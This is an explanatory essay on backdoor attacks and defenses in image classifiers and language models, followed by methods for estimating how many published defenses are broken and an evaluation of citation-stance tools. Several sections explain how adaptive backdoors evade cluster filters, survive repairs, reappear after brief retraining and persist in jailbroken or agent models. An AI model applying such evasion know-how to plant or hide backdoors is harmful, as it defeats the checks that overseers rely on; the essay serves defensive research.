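According to *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), every defense has to make some assumption, because otherwise finding poisoned examples isn't a well-defined task. If many photos labeled "dog" in a training set contain a tennis ball, a classifier may learn to call anything with a tennis ball a dog, whether an attacker added the balls or they were in the original photos.

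Neural Cleanse, a well-known inspection method, looks for an unusually small change that makes the model put every picture in the same category, treats that change as the trigger and trains the model to ignore it. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, tested it on seven backdoors. It removed three, but the other four still worked at least 97% of the time. Two of those four have triggers that blend into or warp the whole picture, so there is no small change to find.

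Some backdoor defenses rest on assumptions that fit newer systems poorly. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), which concerns backdoors in AI agents, notes that filtering training data requires access to that data, but the attacker it studies edits the weights directly. Searching for a small pattern that forces one fixed answer also makes little sense when the trigger is a situation and the agent writes out the resulting action word by word.

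### When poisoned pictures don't stand out

A classifier turns each picture into a long list of numbers before choosing a category. It learns to recognize real dogs by how they look and poisoned "dogs" by the trigger, so the two groups tend to form separate clusters. Several filters look for the poisoned cluster and delete its pictures, and the developer then trains a new model on the rest.

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, found these clusters with all six existing attacks they examined. (Qi also led the later re-test of RepNoise and TAR.) They then designed two attacks that encouraged the network to use both the trigger and the picture's ordinary content, which made the clusters overlap. The attacker still controlled only a small part of the training data. The table shows results on CIFAR-10, averaged over three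 runs.

| Filter | Poisoned pictures caught, six earlier attacks | Poisoned pictures caught, two adaptive attacks | Success of adaptive attacks after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signature | 54–98% | 10–13% | 62% and 93% |
| Activation Clustering | 0–100% | 0% | 76% and 98% |
| SCAn | 0–100% | 0% | 78% and 98% |
| SPECTRE | 96–100% | 0–7% | 69% and 95% |

Without any filter, the two adaptive attacks succeeded 76.5% and 97.5% of the time, so filtering barely helped. The result matters most for SPECTRE, which had caught nearly everything before, while Activation Clustering and SCAn had already missed at least one attack completely.

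The adaptive attacks became easier to detect when the attacker poisoned many more pictures, and someone who knew which pictures were poisoned could still find slight differences between the clusters. A better filter might therefore work, but SPECTRE's claim does not hold against an attacker who knows what it looks for.

Researchers still rely on the assumption of separation, though some now test it. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) presents a detector that does so, and evaluates it against one of Qi and colleagues' attacks and a new attack aimed at the detector.

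In at least one setting, triggered inputs have remained distinguishable from clean ones. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) studied language models that reason in hidden numbers instead of words. A simple probe told the two kinds of input apart perfectly, even after two attempts to train the difference away. But the probe had learned from labeled examples of both kinds, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger has no such examples. The paper's proof guarantees only that a certain direction separates at least one triggered input from at least one clean one.

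### Repaired models that relapse

After a repair, researchers usually check that the original trigger no longer works. Zhu and colleagues asked whether the backdoor was still there. They compared activity in the neurons most closely tied to it, using a score much like the one Song and colleagues later used for unlearning:

(S_repaired − S_clean) / (S_backdoored − S_clean)

S measures how closely a model's activity on pictures containing the trigger resembles that of the backdoored model, averaged over the network's layers. A score of 0 means the repaired model looks like one that never had a backdoor, and 1 means the repair changed nothing. Scores often stayed high even when the trigger almost never worked.

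They then made small changes to the trigger without changing the repaired models. Four of the six repair methods had cut the average attack success rate on CIFAR-10 to between 2% and 7%. With the changed trigger, an attacker who knew the models' weights could raise it to between 85% and 96%, and one who could only send queries could raise it to between 43% and 75%.

These figures look very bad for the defenses, but Zhu and colleagues also attacked models that had never had a backdoor. The table averages over all the attacks and repair methods for one type of network.

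| Model | Attacker knows the weights | Attacker can only send queries |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired, CIFAR-10 | 94% | 60% |
| Never poisoned, CIFAR-10 | 85% | 57% |
| Repaired, Tiny ImageNet | 71% | 41% |
| Never poisoned, Tiny ImageNet | 40% | 14% |

On CIFAR-10, most of the success seems to come from ordinary adversarial examples, which fool almost any classifier. The results on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small pictures in 200 categories, are much better evidence that part of the backdoor remained.

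In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) briefly retrained repaired classifiers on a small set of pictures, a few of them poisoned. The backdoor returned with all five repair methods they tested. For ANP and FST, two of the best methods, the average attack success rate rose back to about 82% and 85%. The same training barely implanted the backdoor in models that had never been poisoned, so the repaired models must have kept part of it.

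One repair held. "Exact purification" trains the model on pictures that contain the real trigger but have correct labels. It requires knowing the trigger, so it is more a proof that repair is possible than a practical defense. To see why it worked, Min and colleagues looked at models on the straight line between the backdoored weights and the repaired ones:

w(t) = (1 − t) · w_backdoored + t · w_repaired

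The ordinary repairs had left the model too close to the backdoored one along this line, so a little training could push it back. Exact purification had moved the model much further. Min and colleagues' method, PAM, imitates exact purification by using a reconstructed trigger and calculating its updates from a point between the two models. In their tests, it mostly kept the attack success rate low after retraining.

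An attacker who can retrain a model could plant a new backdoor, so the return of an old one isn't always a practical threat. It matters more if the owner later trains the model on data that outsiders can influence. Retraining tests, like relearning tests for unlearning, mainly show whether a repair removed the backdoor or only hid it.

### Five examples, two passes

In November 2026, Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, ran a similar test on language models with adapters, small sets of added weights that people share online to customize a model. An adapter changes a layer's weights from W to W + βBA, where β is a fixed number, A processes the layer's input and B turns the result into a change in its output. The repair finds the direction u in which the trigger changes the output most, and removes it from B:

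B′ = (I − uuᵀ)B

On a small Qwen model, this cut the attack success rate from 60.4% to zero in a few seconds. But A still responds to the trigger, so the first steps of further training can restore the missing direction. After one pass through five poisoned examples, the attack success rate was back at 92% to 100% for most existing repairs.

The control, a clean base model with no adapter, stayed at 0% after one pass but reached 100% after two. A relapse after one pass is therefore evidence of a leftover backdoor, but a relapse after two is not, because it could happen to any model.

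Fu and Gao also propose a repair, which removes more directions from both A and B and adds some from a harmless adapter. The backdoor's success rate stayed at 0% after one pass and reached about 43% after two, so the repaired model was harder to poison than the clean one. Fu and Gao ran these tests themselves, on models with at most 1.5 billion parameters.

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports a similar contrast for models that handle both pictures and text. After repair by pruning, about 50 poisoned examples were enough to bring the backdoor back, while the paper's own method, OrthoPurify, resisted for longer. The comparison didn't include a model that had never been poisoned, so it can't show how close OrthoPurify comes to a full repair. (Fu and Gao list OrthoPurify among methods tested only with the original trigger, although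 its developers did run this retraining test.)

A more drastic repair again uses distillation, training a fresh model on clean data to copy the suspect one. Many researchers believed that this removed backdoors, since an artificial trigger never appears in clean data and the new model can't learn it. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, built a backdoor around patterns that already occur in ordinary pictures, and it still worked more than 96% of the time after distillation. Distillation may still remove backdoors that use artificial triggers.

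### A survey of 183 papers

Most of these failures involved a new attack or further training, though Neural Cleanse and two of the filters also missed an attack that was older than they were. A defense that stops an attack in one setting can also fail against the same attack when the pictures or the network change. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: The Last Line of Defense*, made the largest study of this problem. ("SoK" stands for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of critical survey.)

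One survey covered 181 papers on backdoor defenses from nine leading security and AI conferences between 2018 and 2025, plus two popular defenses published elsewhere. The survey team recorded by hand each paper's datasets, networks, attacks and measurements, whether it considered an adaptive attacker, and what the defender needed to know or have. Nearly 60% of the defenses work on trained models and 33% work during training.

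About 80% of the papers came with code. Only 58% considered an adaptive attacker (67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences). About 5% reported how long the defense takes to run. The newest of the five most commonly tested attacks dated from 2021, and few papers tested clean-label attacks, in which every poisoned example keeps its correct label.

The survey gives two versions of one of its main figures. Its introduction reports that over 73% of the defenses were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, while its conclusion reports that 73% were tested *only* on those two datasets. The first version is more plausible because the survey also finds that most papers used three datasets. Only about 20% used the more challenging ImageNet-1K.

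Abad and colleagues then ran 15 of the defenses themselves (their abstract says 16) against five attacks. They used four types of network and three datasets: MNIST, ImageNet-1K and CIFAR-100, which has small pictures in a hundred categories. The 2,798 runs that succeeded took more than 170 days of computing on graphics processors. The table shows some average results with 5% of the training data poisoned. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the accuracy on ordinary pictures.

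| Defense | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|
| PDB | 22% / 62% | Did not finish |
| NAD | 21% / 62% | 50% / 0.1% |
| I-BAU | 26% / 39% | 4% / 2% |
| Trap and Replace | 18% / 53% | 11% / 14% |
| BadExpert | 88% / 82% | 69% / 77% |
| Metasift | 48% / 12% | 0.5% / 71% |

PDB and NAD did best on MNIST, where they kept accuracy above 90% and the attack success rate mostly below 20%. They were also among the best on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet-1K, PDB exceeded the 10-hour limit and NAD reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance. NAD's 50% attack success rate there means little, because the rate was also 50% without a backdoor, and a classifier that gives every picture the same answer will sometimes give the one the attacker wants.

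Metasift was the only defense that worked well on ImageNet-1K, but it severely reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100. A defense that works on a harder dataset can therefore fail on an easier one.

Some defenses harmed models that had no backdoor. I-BAU left CIFAR-100 classifiers trained on clean data with about 40% accuracy, compared with 72% to 91% for undefended ones. Results also varied by chance. When Abad and colleagues repeated one test ten times, the attack success rate fluctuated widely for more than half of the defenses.

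They also calculated how consistent each defense was, by averaging the distance between its attack success rate on each dataset and its mean across datasets:

average of |ASR_dataset − ASR_mean|

The three most consistent defenses were Trap and Replace, I-BAU and PDB. On ImageNet-1K, the first two removed most of the classifier's accuracy and PDB never finished, so a defense can score well for consistency and still be useless.

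Abad and colleagues used each defense's default settings, which they acknowledge probably made several look worse than they could be. Tuning NAD for large pictures might well improve its result. Developers who tested only on small pictures may also never have claimed that their defenses work on large ones. Failures of this kind mostly show that a claim is narrow, whereas the adaptive attack on SPECTRE contradicted SPECTRE's results on the kind of data it was built for.

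A defense can fail in a new setting even if every step works. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) applied BPO, a method for image classifiers, to a program that finds documents for an AI search agent. BPO plants its own backdoor and then removes it, in the hope of also removing the attacker's. BPO added and removed its own backdoor as planned, but the attacker's survived. The paper leaves it to future work to adapt BPO properly for document search.

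### Which defenses held in language models?

Several defenses work against conventional backdoors in language models. In *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (2026), a standard backdoor in Llama 3.1 8B had a 95.2% success rate on harmful requests. Repeating the model's safety training reduced this to zero. BEEAR, which trains the model to behave well even when something pushes its internal activity in a harmful direction, reduced it to 0.5%. CROW, which trains the model to process text more consistently from one layer to the next, reduced it to 7.2%. Pruning reduced it only to 74.0%, and quantization did not reduce it (97.1%).

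In *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested BEEAR, CROW and two other defenses on the same model against a wider range of backdoors. The poisoned examples had false labels in half of the tests and correct labels in the other half. The table shows attack success rates averaged over three datasets and three types of trigger.

| Defense | False labels | Correct labels |
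|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 95% |
| BEEAR | 17% | 90% |
| CROW | 16% | 91% |
| RepGuard | 92% | 31% |
| DeCE | 60% | 63% |

BEEAR and CROW again worked well against the conventional kind of backdoor but did almost nothing against the other, while RepGuard did the reverse. To find out why, Zeng and colleagues broke the internal activity of another model, Gemma 2 9B, into simpler "features" and examined the 60 that contributed most to each backdoor. With false labels, 27 to 35 of these features became active only when the poisoned model saw the trigger, compared with 10 to 16 with correct labels. More of the correct-label backdoor ran through features the model also used for normal work, so a defense that looks for a distinct backdoor signal would miss much of it.

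Zeng and colleagues suppressed both kinds by resetting the suspicious features to normal values, which usually cut the attack success rate to 15% or less. But they found those features by comparing clean and poisoned models with and without the trigger, and a real defender rarely has all of that.

Newer attacks have got past other defenses. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) planted a backdoor while a model was being trained on problems with checkable answers, and the defenses it tested reduced the attack's success by only about 10% on average. In *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026), the trigger appears in the model's own earlier answer instead of the user's message. Four defenses barely helped, which the paper attributes to their looking for oddities in the input. In *Thinking Wrong in Silence*, which tested the models that reason in hidden numbers, the backdoor still worked at least 99% of the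 time after further training on clean data at normal strength, and only much more aggressive training removed it.

Since BEEAR and RepGuard fail on different backdoors, an obvious idea is to combine defenses. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research program on backdoors, calls such redundancy a critical insight and describes both detection and repair as still difficult. However, combining defenses could greatly reduce a model's accuracy, because several that Abad and colleagues tested made a clean model much less accurate even on their own.

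## What share of published defenses is later broken?

Nobody knows what share of published defenses would fail a good re-test. In the best-known studies, Tramèr and colleagues got past all thirteen of the defenses against adversarial examples that they attacked, and Nasr and colleagues judged none of the twelve language-model defenses they attacked to be robust. Both teams chose which defenses to attack, so neither result is a failure rate for the field.

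If the thirteen defenses had been chosen at random, the failure of all thirteen would be good evidence that most defenses are breakable. When a share p of all defenses can be broken, the chance that thirteen random picks all break is p^13, which is below 5% for any p below about 79%. Because these thirteen were hand-picked, their failure is compatible with a much lower share.

### Why the targets aren't typical

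Tramèr and colleagues published results for every defense they initially selected, so they didn't reach thirteen out of thirteen by leaving out survivors. But they picked one defense per idea, so their result is a share of ideas, and the share of papers could be very different. Adversarial training is the main approach that held up, and *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) mentions dozens of variants of it that are practically the same to an attacker. Suppose nine ideas with one paper each fail, and a tenth idea with thirty papers holds. Then 90% of the ideas fail, but only 23% of the papers (9 of 39).

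Some attackers choose defenses that already look suspicious. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) describes breaking Sabre, an image defense with "clear signs of a flawed evaluation" caused by between one and three bugs. Attackers who look for such signs will probably break a larger share of the defenses they try than attackers who choose at random. Attackers may also favor well-regarded defenses, which may be better than average, and this would lower the share broken. It's hard to say which effect is larger.

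Selective publication also inflates the share of defenses that appear broken. A failed attack is hard to publish because it may only show that the attacker wasn't good enough. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose researchers attack 100 defenses and break 50. If they publish 80% of the successful attacks and 10% of the failed ones, readers see 40 broken defenses and 5 that held, so the share broken appears to be 89% instead of 50%.

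Many successful attacks probably also go unpublished. According to *AutoAdvExBench*, academics don't usually see breaking a single defense as a research contribution, so published attacks tend to break eight or more at once. More defenses may therefore have been broken than the literature shows, even if the failure rate among published tests is higher than the rate among all published defenses.

Most defenses probably never get a published re-test. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues put the ratio at one re-evaluation paper for every ten defense papers. One re-evaluation can cover a dozen defenses, but different teams often choose the same ones. Among tamper-resistant safeguards, *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026, revised version) tested six, Qi and colleagues tested two, and the toolkit *TamperBench* (2026) includes seven. Together they cover twelve different defenses,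 not fifteen, because Booster, SDD and TAR each appear twice.

### The nearest thing to a complete sample

No study appears to have attacked a random sample of published safety defenses, or a complete set of them. Athalye and colleagues came closest, testing all nine ICLR 2018 image defenses that met their criteria and breaking seven, one of them only partly. Their criteria excluded three other defenses from the conference, two with mathematical proofs and one that claimed protection only against attackers who can't see inside the model. One of the nine papers hadn't proposed its detection method as a defense, and without it the count is six of eight. This is a good record of one conference in one year, but it is weak evidence about jailbreak filters in 2026.

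Larger studies have collected defenses without attacking most of them. Abad and colleagues recorded how 183 backdoor papers tested their defenses, but ran only about fifteen defenses themselves. For *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues searched almost all of the 612,495 preprints posted to arXiv in ten years and found 1,652 that might concern defenses against adversarial examples. They selected 211 by hand for variety and available code, and got 46 of the defenses to work. AI agents then attacked those 46. The researchers warn that a successful attack isn't a definitive break, because they may have simplified the defense or chosen poor settings for it.

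*SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (2026) compares sixteen jailbreak defenses using nine existing attacks. The paper calls the defenses "representative", but they are not a random sample, and the attacks were not designed for each defense.

### Upper and lower limits

Even without a random sample, the evidence can rule some answers out. Suppose there are N defenses, researchers have re-tested t of them, and b of those broke. Nobody knows about the other N − t. If none of them would fail, the total number of failures is b. If all of them would fail, it is b + N − t. So

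b/N ≤ share that would fail ≤ (b + N − t)/N

The gap between the limits is (N − t)/N, the share of defenses that nobody has re-tested. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) gives the same rule for missing data in general. The gap narrows only when more defenses are re-tested, no matter how dramatic any one break is.

According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), Cochran used such limits in 1953 for surveys with missing data, but gave them up because they were often very wide. Manski later applied them to questions of cause and effect. For defenses, wide limits accurately show how little testing anyone has done.

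Zloczower and colleagues listed fifteen safeguards and tested six. If all six count as failures, between 40% and 100% of the fifteen would fail, depending on the nine that were not tested. If VAA counts as a survivor because it withstood the attack on one model, the range is 33% to 93%.

Qi and colleagues broke two more of the fifteen, RepNoise and TAR. Including their results raises the lower limits to 53% and 47% but does not change the upper limits. So at least about half of these fifteen safeguards fail against some longer or slightly different attack.

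The limits for the twelve ICLR 2018 defenses are much closer together, at 58% and 83%, because Athalye and colleagues tested nine of them. For image defenses as a whole, the limits are too far apart to be useful. *AutoAdvExBench* counts over thirty published defenses that later work showed to be ineffective. Using its 1,652 candidate papers as the total, though some aren't really about defenses, gives a lower limit of about 2% and an upper limit close to 100%.

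The 93% upper limit also assumes that every "held" verdict is correct. VAA withstood an attack that wasn't designed for it. If a better attack would break VAA, the upper limit goes back up to 100%.

### Where to draw the line

The answer also depends on how much protection a defense must lose before it counts as broken. Nasr and colleagues tested seven defenses on the same office assistant, where their attack always succeeded without a defense. The defenses stopped between 1% (Spotlighting) and 29% (PIGuard) of the attacks. Three of the seven are broken if that means stopping less than a tenth of the attacks, six if it means less than a fifth, and all seven if it means less than a third.

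Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defenses they tested, but only most of the thirteen would count as broken if "broken" meant no better than an undefended model. For ICLR 2018, counting only complete breaks reduces the number of broken defenses from seven of nine to six of nine, and reduces the lower and upper limits on the share broken to 50% and 75%.

VAA held on Zephyr but not on Llama 3.1, so it counts as broken if failing on one model is enough, but not if a defense has to fail on every model. If developers promised only that the six defenses would withstand short attacks, the long attack didn't test their claims, and the share broken could still be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

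### Adding time

A simple percentage of broken defenses can mislead, because a defense published last month has had less time to fail than one published in 2020. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, accounts for this difference. It can include patients who are still alive when a study ends, because they lived at least that long. Statisticians call such cases censored. Here, a defense is censored when we know only that nobody had observed it fail by a certain time.

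Suppose ten defenses come out on the same day. Three break, at months 4, 7 and 13. Two survive re-tests, one last seen to hold at month 6 and the other at month 12. Nobody ever re-tests the remaining five. The usual method, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, calculates the chance of lasting beyond month t as

S(t) = product of (1 − dₖ/nₖ) over all break times tₖ up to t

Here dₖ is the number of defenses that break at time tₖ, and nₖ is the number still under observation just before tₖ. Each factor is the share of those nₖ defenses that do not break that month. The table shows the calculation for the five tested defenses, then for all ten with the untested five wrongly recorded as having held for 24 months.

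| Month | What happens | Five tested: under observation | Five tested: estimated survival | All ten: under observation | All ten: estimated survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | One breaks | 5 | 4/5 = 80% | 10 | 9/10 = 90% |
| 6 | One last seen to hold | 4 | 80% | 9 | 90% |
| 7 | One breaks | 3 | 80% × 2/3 = 53% | 8 | 90% × 7/8 = 79% |
| 12 | One last seen to hold | 2 | 53% | 7 | 79% |
| 13 | One breaks | 1 | 53% × 0 = 0% | 6 | 79% × 5/6 = 66% |

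A defense last seen to hold at month 6 drops out of the calculation after that month without counting as a failure, so only three of the five are left at month 7.

The estimate of 0% is fragile because it depends on a single defense. If the defense that held at month 12 had also held in a test at month 14, two defenses would have been under observation at month 13, and the estimate would have been 27%.

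The 66% is worse than fragile, because it treats five untested defenses as if someone had observed them surviving. In a survival study, a patient counts as alive at 24 months because someone saw the patient alive and would have recorded a death. Nobody attacked these five defenses, so even a glaring weakness would have gone unnoticed. They have been observed for zero months, and recording them that way gives the same 0% as leaving them out.

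The 0% estimate is also unreliable for all ten defenses, because it depends on the untested ones being as weak as the tested ones. Three of the ten are known to have broken by month 13, so the share that would last longer is between 0% and 70%, and the mistaken 66% is near the top of that range.

The number of months a defense survives is also a poor measure of its strength, and the hours of skilled attack it withstands would be a better one. A flawed defense is usually flawed from the day it is published, so the date of the break mostly shows when someone attacked it, though some breaks only become possible with a new technique or a more capable attacker. If twice as many people attacked defenses, estimated survival would fall faster even though the defenses were no worse.

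*Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis* (Raff, 2020) studies how long it takes to reproduce machine-learning papers. Raff had tried to reproduce 255 papers and succeeded with 162. The analysis treats the other 93 as censored, meaning that more work might still reproduce them, which is legitimate because Raff had tried each one. Raff had no record of the time spent on the failures and assumed 218.8 days for each, the average for the 90 successes with known dates. Using the median, 53.5 days, gave similar conclusions. Raff made all the attempts, so the results partly reflect one person's skills, as they would if a single attacker tested a set of defenses.

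### Lessons from software vulnerabilities

Studies of software vulnerabilities show how to do survival analysis in security, and how it can go wrong. Many of these studies use CVE numbers, which identify publicly known vulnerabilities.

In *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades*, Przymus, Weiner and colleagues (2026) studied 6,464 vulnerabilities in the core of the Linux operating system. They measured the time from when a programmer introduced the flaw to the first fix in a given version of Linux. They correctly treated flaws that were still unfixed when the study ended as censored, not as fixed. However, they also dropped cases where either date was missing, which may have removed some flaws that nobody had fixed.

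In *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines*, Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2020) looked for public exploits, or working attack code, for 75,807 vulnerabilities. They found exploits for only 3,164, about 4%, and the median wait for those was two days. Someone who studied only these vulnerabilities might conclude that an exploit usually appears within days, even though none appeared for the other 96% during the study. A list of broken defenses would be misleading in the same way because it omits the defenses that have not been broken.

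Papers can also lose the denominator when they cite a figure. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues, 2023) cites Householder and colleagues as showing that 75% of vulnerabilities have an exploit within 28 days. Householder and colleagues reported 4.1% within a year, so the 75% presumably covers only vulnerabilities that got an exploit.

*The Secret Life of CVEs* also has a selection problem. It reports a median of 34 days to fix a vulnerability, but includes only cases fixed within a year, about 62,800 of 97,700. Of these, 20% took more than 150 days. If all the excluded cases took longer than a year, the median for the whole set would be a little under 150 days, more than four times the reported figure.

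Public records also miss breaks that attackers keep secret. Someone who breaks a defense to misuse a model has no reason to publish the break. Software vulnerabilities can similarly stay secret for years. Ablon and Bogart's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) studied a collection of more than 200 undisclosed vulnerabilities. Their average life expectancy was 6.9 years, and 40% were still unknown to the public, according to Federal Times' *New study on software vulnerabilities could be resource for policymakers* (2017). Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* calls the collection small and possibly unusual, and adds that critics worry more about hostile governments secretly finding a vulnerability than about it becoming public.

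### What a representative study would need

A study that could measure the failure rate would start by listing every defense paper that meets a written rule. The rule might cover all papers at ten named conferences from 2023 to 2025 that propose a defense against one of the problems described here, plus preprints found by a fixed search. Two people would screen each paper independently, and the team would publish the list and its plan before attacking any of the defenses.

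Suppose the list has 300 defenses and the team draws 60 at random. If 48 of them break, the 95% confidence interval for the whole list is roughly 68% to 88%. If the team had instead chosen the 60 itself, the same result would guarantee only that the share is between 16% and 96%. To compare kinds of defense, such as filters and unlearning, the team would need a random sample of each.

*From Runnable to Verifiable* (Chen, 2026) used much of this design to study AI tools that check software vulnerabilities. Chen registered the plan in advance, had two screeners agree on 104 papers, and ran a sample of 18. In 20 of 30 checks, the claimed sign of a vulnerability still appeared after the vulnerability was fixed, which shows why a test needs controls. For defenses, the team would also run each attack on an undefended model and check that the judge doesn't count harmless answers as successes.

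Defenses without working code would have to stay in the sample. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) cites a study by Olszewski and colleagues of nearly 750 machine-learning papers at four security conferences. In that study, 40% of the papers came with code or other materials, and 44% of those ran, or about 18% of all the papers. At that rate, about 11 of the 60 sampled defenses would run. If nine of those broke, the share broken in the whole sample could be anywhere from 15% to 97%, because the other 49 would be untested. The team would therefore have to rebuild many defenses and confirm that each one reproduces its original result before attacking it.

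Every defense would face the same amount of testing, perhaps 40 hours of expert work on attacks designed for it. The team would record how many hours each break took and treat defenses still unbroken at 40 hours as censored. Survival analysis would work properly because every surviving defense would have been tested for the full period.

The team would also need rules for recording the results:

- Before any attack, two people record the threat model, the claimed success rates and the version of the paper. A third settles disagreements. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) used a similar procedure to review thirty papers, and marked missing information as "unclear from text".
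- The team lists successful attacks outside the original threat model separately.
- A defense is broken if it stops less than a fifth of the attacks that succeed without it. It is weakened if it stops more than that but clearly less than its paper claimed, and it has held if the claim survives the full 40 hours. The team also reports the totals for other cutoffs.
- A defense that nobody can get to work is "not reproduced" and counts as unknown. *TamperBench* gives an example. Its version of a safeguard called RSN-Tune showed no benefit, and neither did the original code.
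- Each defense counts once, however many teams have tested it. Variants of the same idea share a label, so that readers can count either ideas or papers.
- If the team changes a rule partway through, it goes back and applies the new rule to every paper.

Attacking 60 defenses would take substantial but manageable work. Carlini described two and a half hours as a normal time for breaking an image defense, and at that rate 60 defenses would take 150 hours. If every attack took the full 40 hours, the total would be 2,400 hours, or a little over a year of one person's work, plus the time to rebuild missing code. According to *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026), Olszewski and colleagues spent more than eight person-years just checking whether other people's results could be reproduced.

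## How well do automated tools read what a citation says?

Attacking 60 defenses could take more than a year of expert work, so it would help if software could find the broken ones by reading what later papers write about them. Citation counts can't identify broken defenses, because a paper that breaks a defense raises the count as much as a paper that builds on it. Some tools therefore classify citation stance, which is whether a citing passage supports, disputes or only mentions the cited work.

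The main example is scite, a commercial citation index. Its developers, Nicholson, Mordaunt and colleagues (2021), had by then analyzed over 25 million full-text articles and classified more than 880 million citation statements. Scite labels each statement as giving supporting evidence for the cited work, giving contrasting evidence or simply mentioning the work.

### From sentence to label

Suppose a paper contains the sentence "Unlike Smith et al. [12], we find that this filter stops few new attacks." A stance tool extracts that sentence from the paper's full text, usually with the sentences on either side, and matches item 12 in the reference list to a publication record. A classifier then labels the passage, in this case probably as "contrasting". The tool totals the labels for each publication, so someone who looks up Smith's paper might see 4 supporting, 130 mentioning and 1 contrasting.

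Citations can get lost before they reach the classifier. If the publisher doesn't share the full text, the tool can't extract the citing sentence. Matching citations to database records also fails fairly often, because reference lists contain errors and titles change between versions of a paper. *Citing Less Critically* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) matched 86.7% of 132,913 citations from recent papers to a large bibliographic database.

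The classifier may also be given too little text. A paper might describe a defense neutrally in one sentence and report breaking it two pages later, and a tool that reads three sentences at a time would record the citation only as a mention.

### Ninety-eight citations of retracted papers

In *Evaluating the Accuracy of scite, a Smart Citation Index* (2023), the librarians Bakker, Theis-Mahon and Brown tested scite by looking up 324 references to retracted papers. They had found these references in 286 systematic reviews (papers that gather and appraise all the research on a question) while studying how such reviews in pharmacy treat retracted papers.

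They coded a citation as supporting if the review included the retracted paper in its results without noting the retraction or seriously criticizing the research. They coded it as contrasting if the review described the paper as retracted or discussed concerns about it, and as mentioning if the review cited the paper only in passing.

Scite had over a billion citation statements by March 2022, but it had labels for fewer than a third of these references. Eleven of the cited papers weren't in scite. Of the other 313 references, 97 (31%) were missing and 118 (38%) had no label because scite lacked the full text. That left 98, which the table sorts by both sets of labels.

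| Coders' label | Scite: supporting | Scite: mentioning | Scite: contrasting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 2 | 40 | 0 | 42 |
| Mentioning | 0 | 39 | 0 | 39 |
| Contrasting | 0 | 17 | 0 | 17 |
| Total | 2 | 96 | 0 | 98 |

Researchers usually describe a classifier's accuracy with three numbers for each label. Precision is the share of the citations given a label that deserve it. Recall is the share of the citations deserving a label that get it. The F-measure combines them:

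F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F-measure is very low if either precision or recall is very low. A tool can't score well by applying a label only when it is certain, or by applying it to everything that might fit.

| Label | Precision | Recall | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/42 = 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Mentioning | 39/96 = 0.41 | 39/39 = 1.00 | 0.58 |
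| Contrasting | 0/0, undefined | 0/17 = 0 | 0 |

(Bakker and colleagues list 0.096 for the first F-measure, presumably because of rounding, and 0 for the undefined precision.)

The F-measure of 0.58 is only slightly higher than the 0.57 a program would have scored by labeling all 98 citations as "mentioning". That program would also have agreed with the coders on 39 citations, only two fewer than scite.

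The coders saw scite's label before deciding whether they agreed with it. This may have made them more likely to accept the label, so any bias probably favored scite.

### What counts as contrasting?

In *Reply to Bakker et al*, Rife, Nicholson and colleagues (2025) argue that the librarians measured something different from what scite measures. They say the study coded whether a review's authors knew about a retraction or engaged critically with the paper, whereas scite looks for new evidence for or against a claim. All four respondents disclose that they work for and own shares in Research Solutions, the company that owns scite.

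The people who labeled scite's training examples followed the same strict rule. "In contrast to several studies" counts as contrasting if the citing paper then reports looking for the same effect and not finding it. "Consistent with these findings" counts as only a mention if another citation follows. A sentence that calls a paper linking vaccines to autism "now-discredited" also counts as only a mention, because it criticizes the paper without presenting evidence.

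Rife and colleagues also object to the sample, saying that citations of retracted papers in systematic reviews offer unusually few chances to support or contradict a claim. Retractions are a tiny part of scientific disagreement, since there were about 64,000 at the time, compared with 6.4 million contrasting citations in scite. An independent study of disagreement in science didn't include retraction in its definition. Rife and colleagues welcome outside tests, but say that a test can measure scite's accuracy only if it uses scite's definitions or similar ones. Until someone publishes such a test, they refer readers to their own 2021 assessment.

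To illustrate the mismatch, they offered three passages that scite had labeled as mentioning, and explained how the librarians would have coded each one. The librarians answered in the same issue, in Bakker, Theis-Mahon and Brown (2025), in *Authors’ Reply to Rife et al*. None of the three examples holds up very well:

- The first passage cites a 2014 paper that, as far as the librarians could find, nobody had retracted. Scite's staff had apparently confused it with a retracted 2013 paper by the same group with almost the same title.
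- The second passage defines a medical condition in a review's introduction. Scite's staff said the librarians would call it supporting, but the librarians say they would have called it mentioning, as scite did.
- The third passage comes from a review whose subject is retraction itself. The librarians say this is too different from their study for them to guess how they would have coded it.

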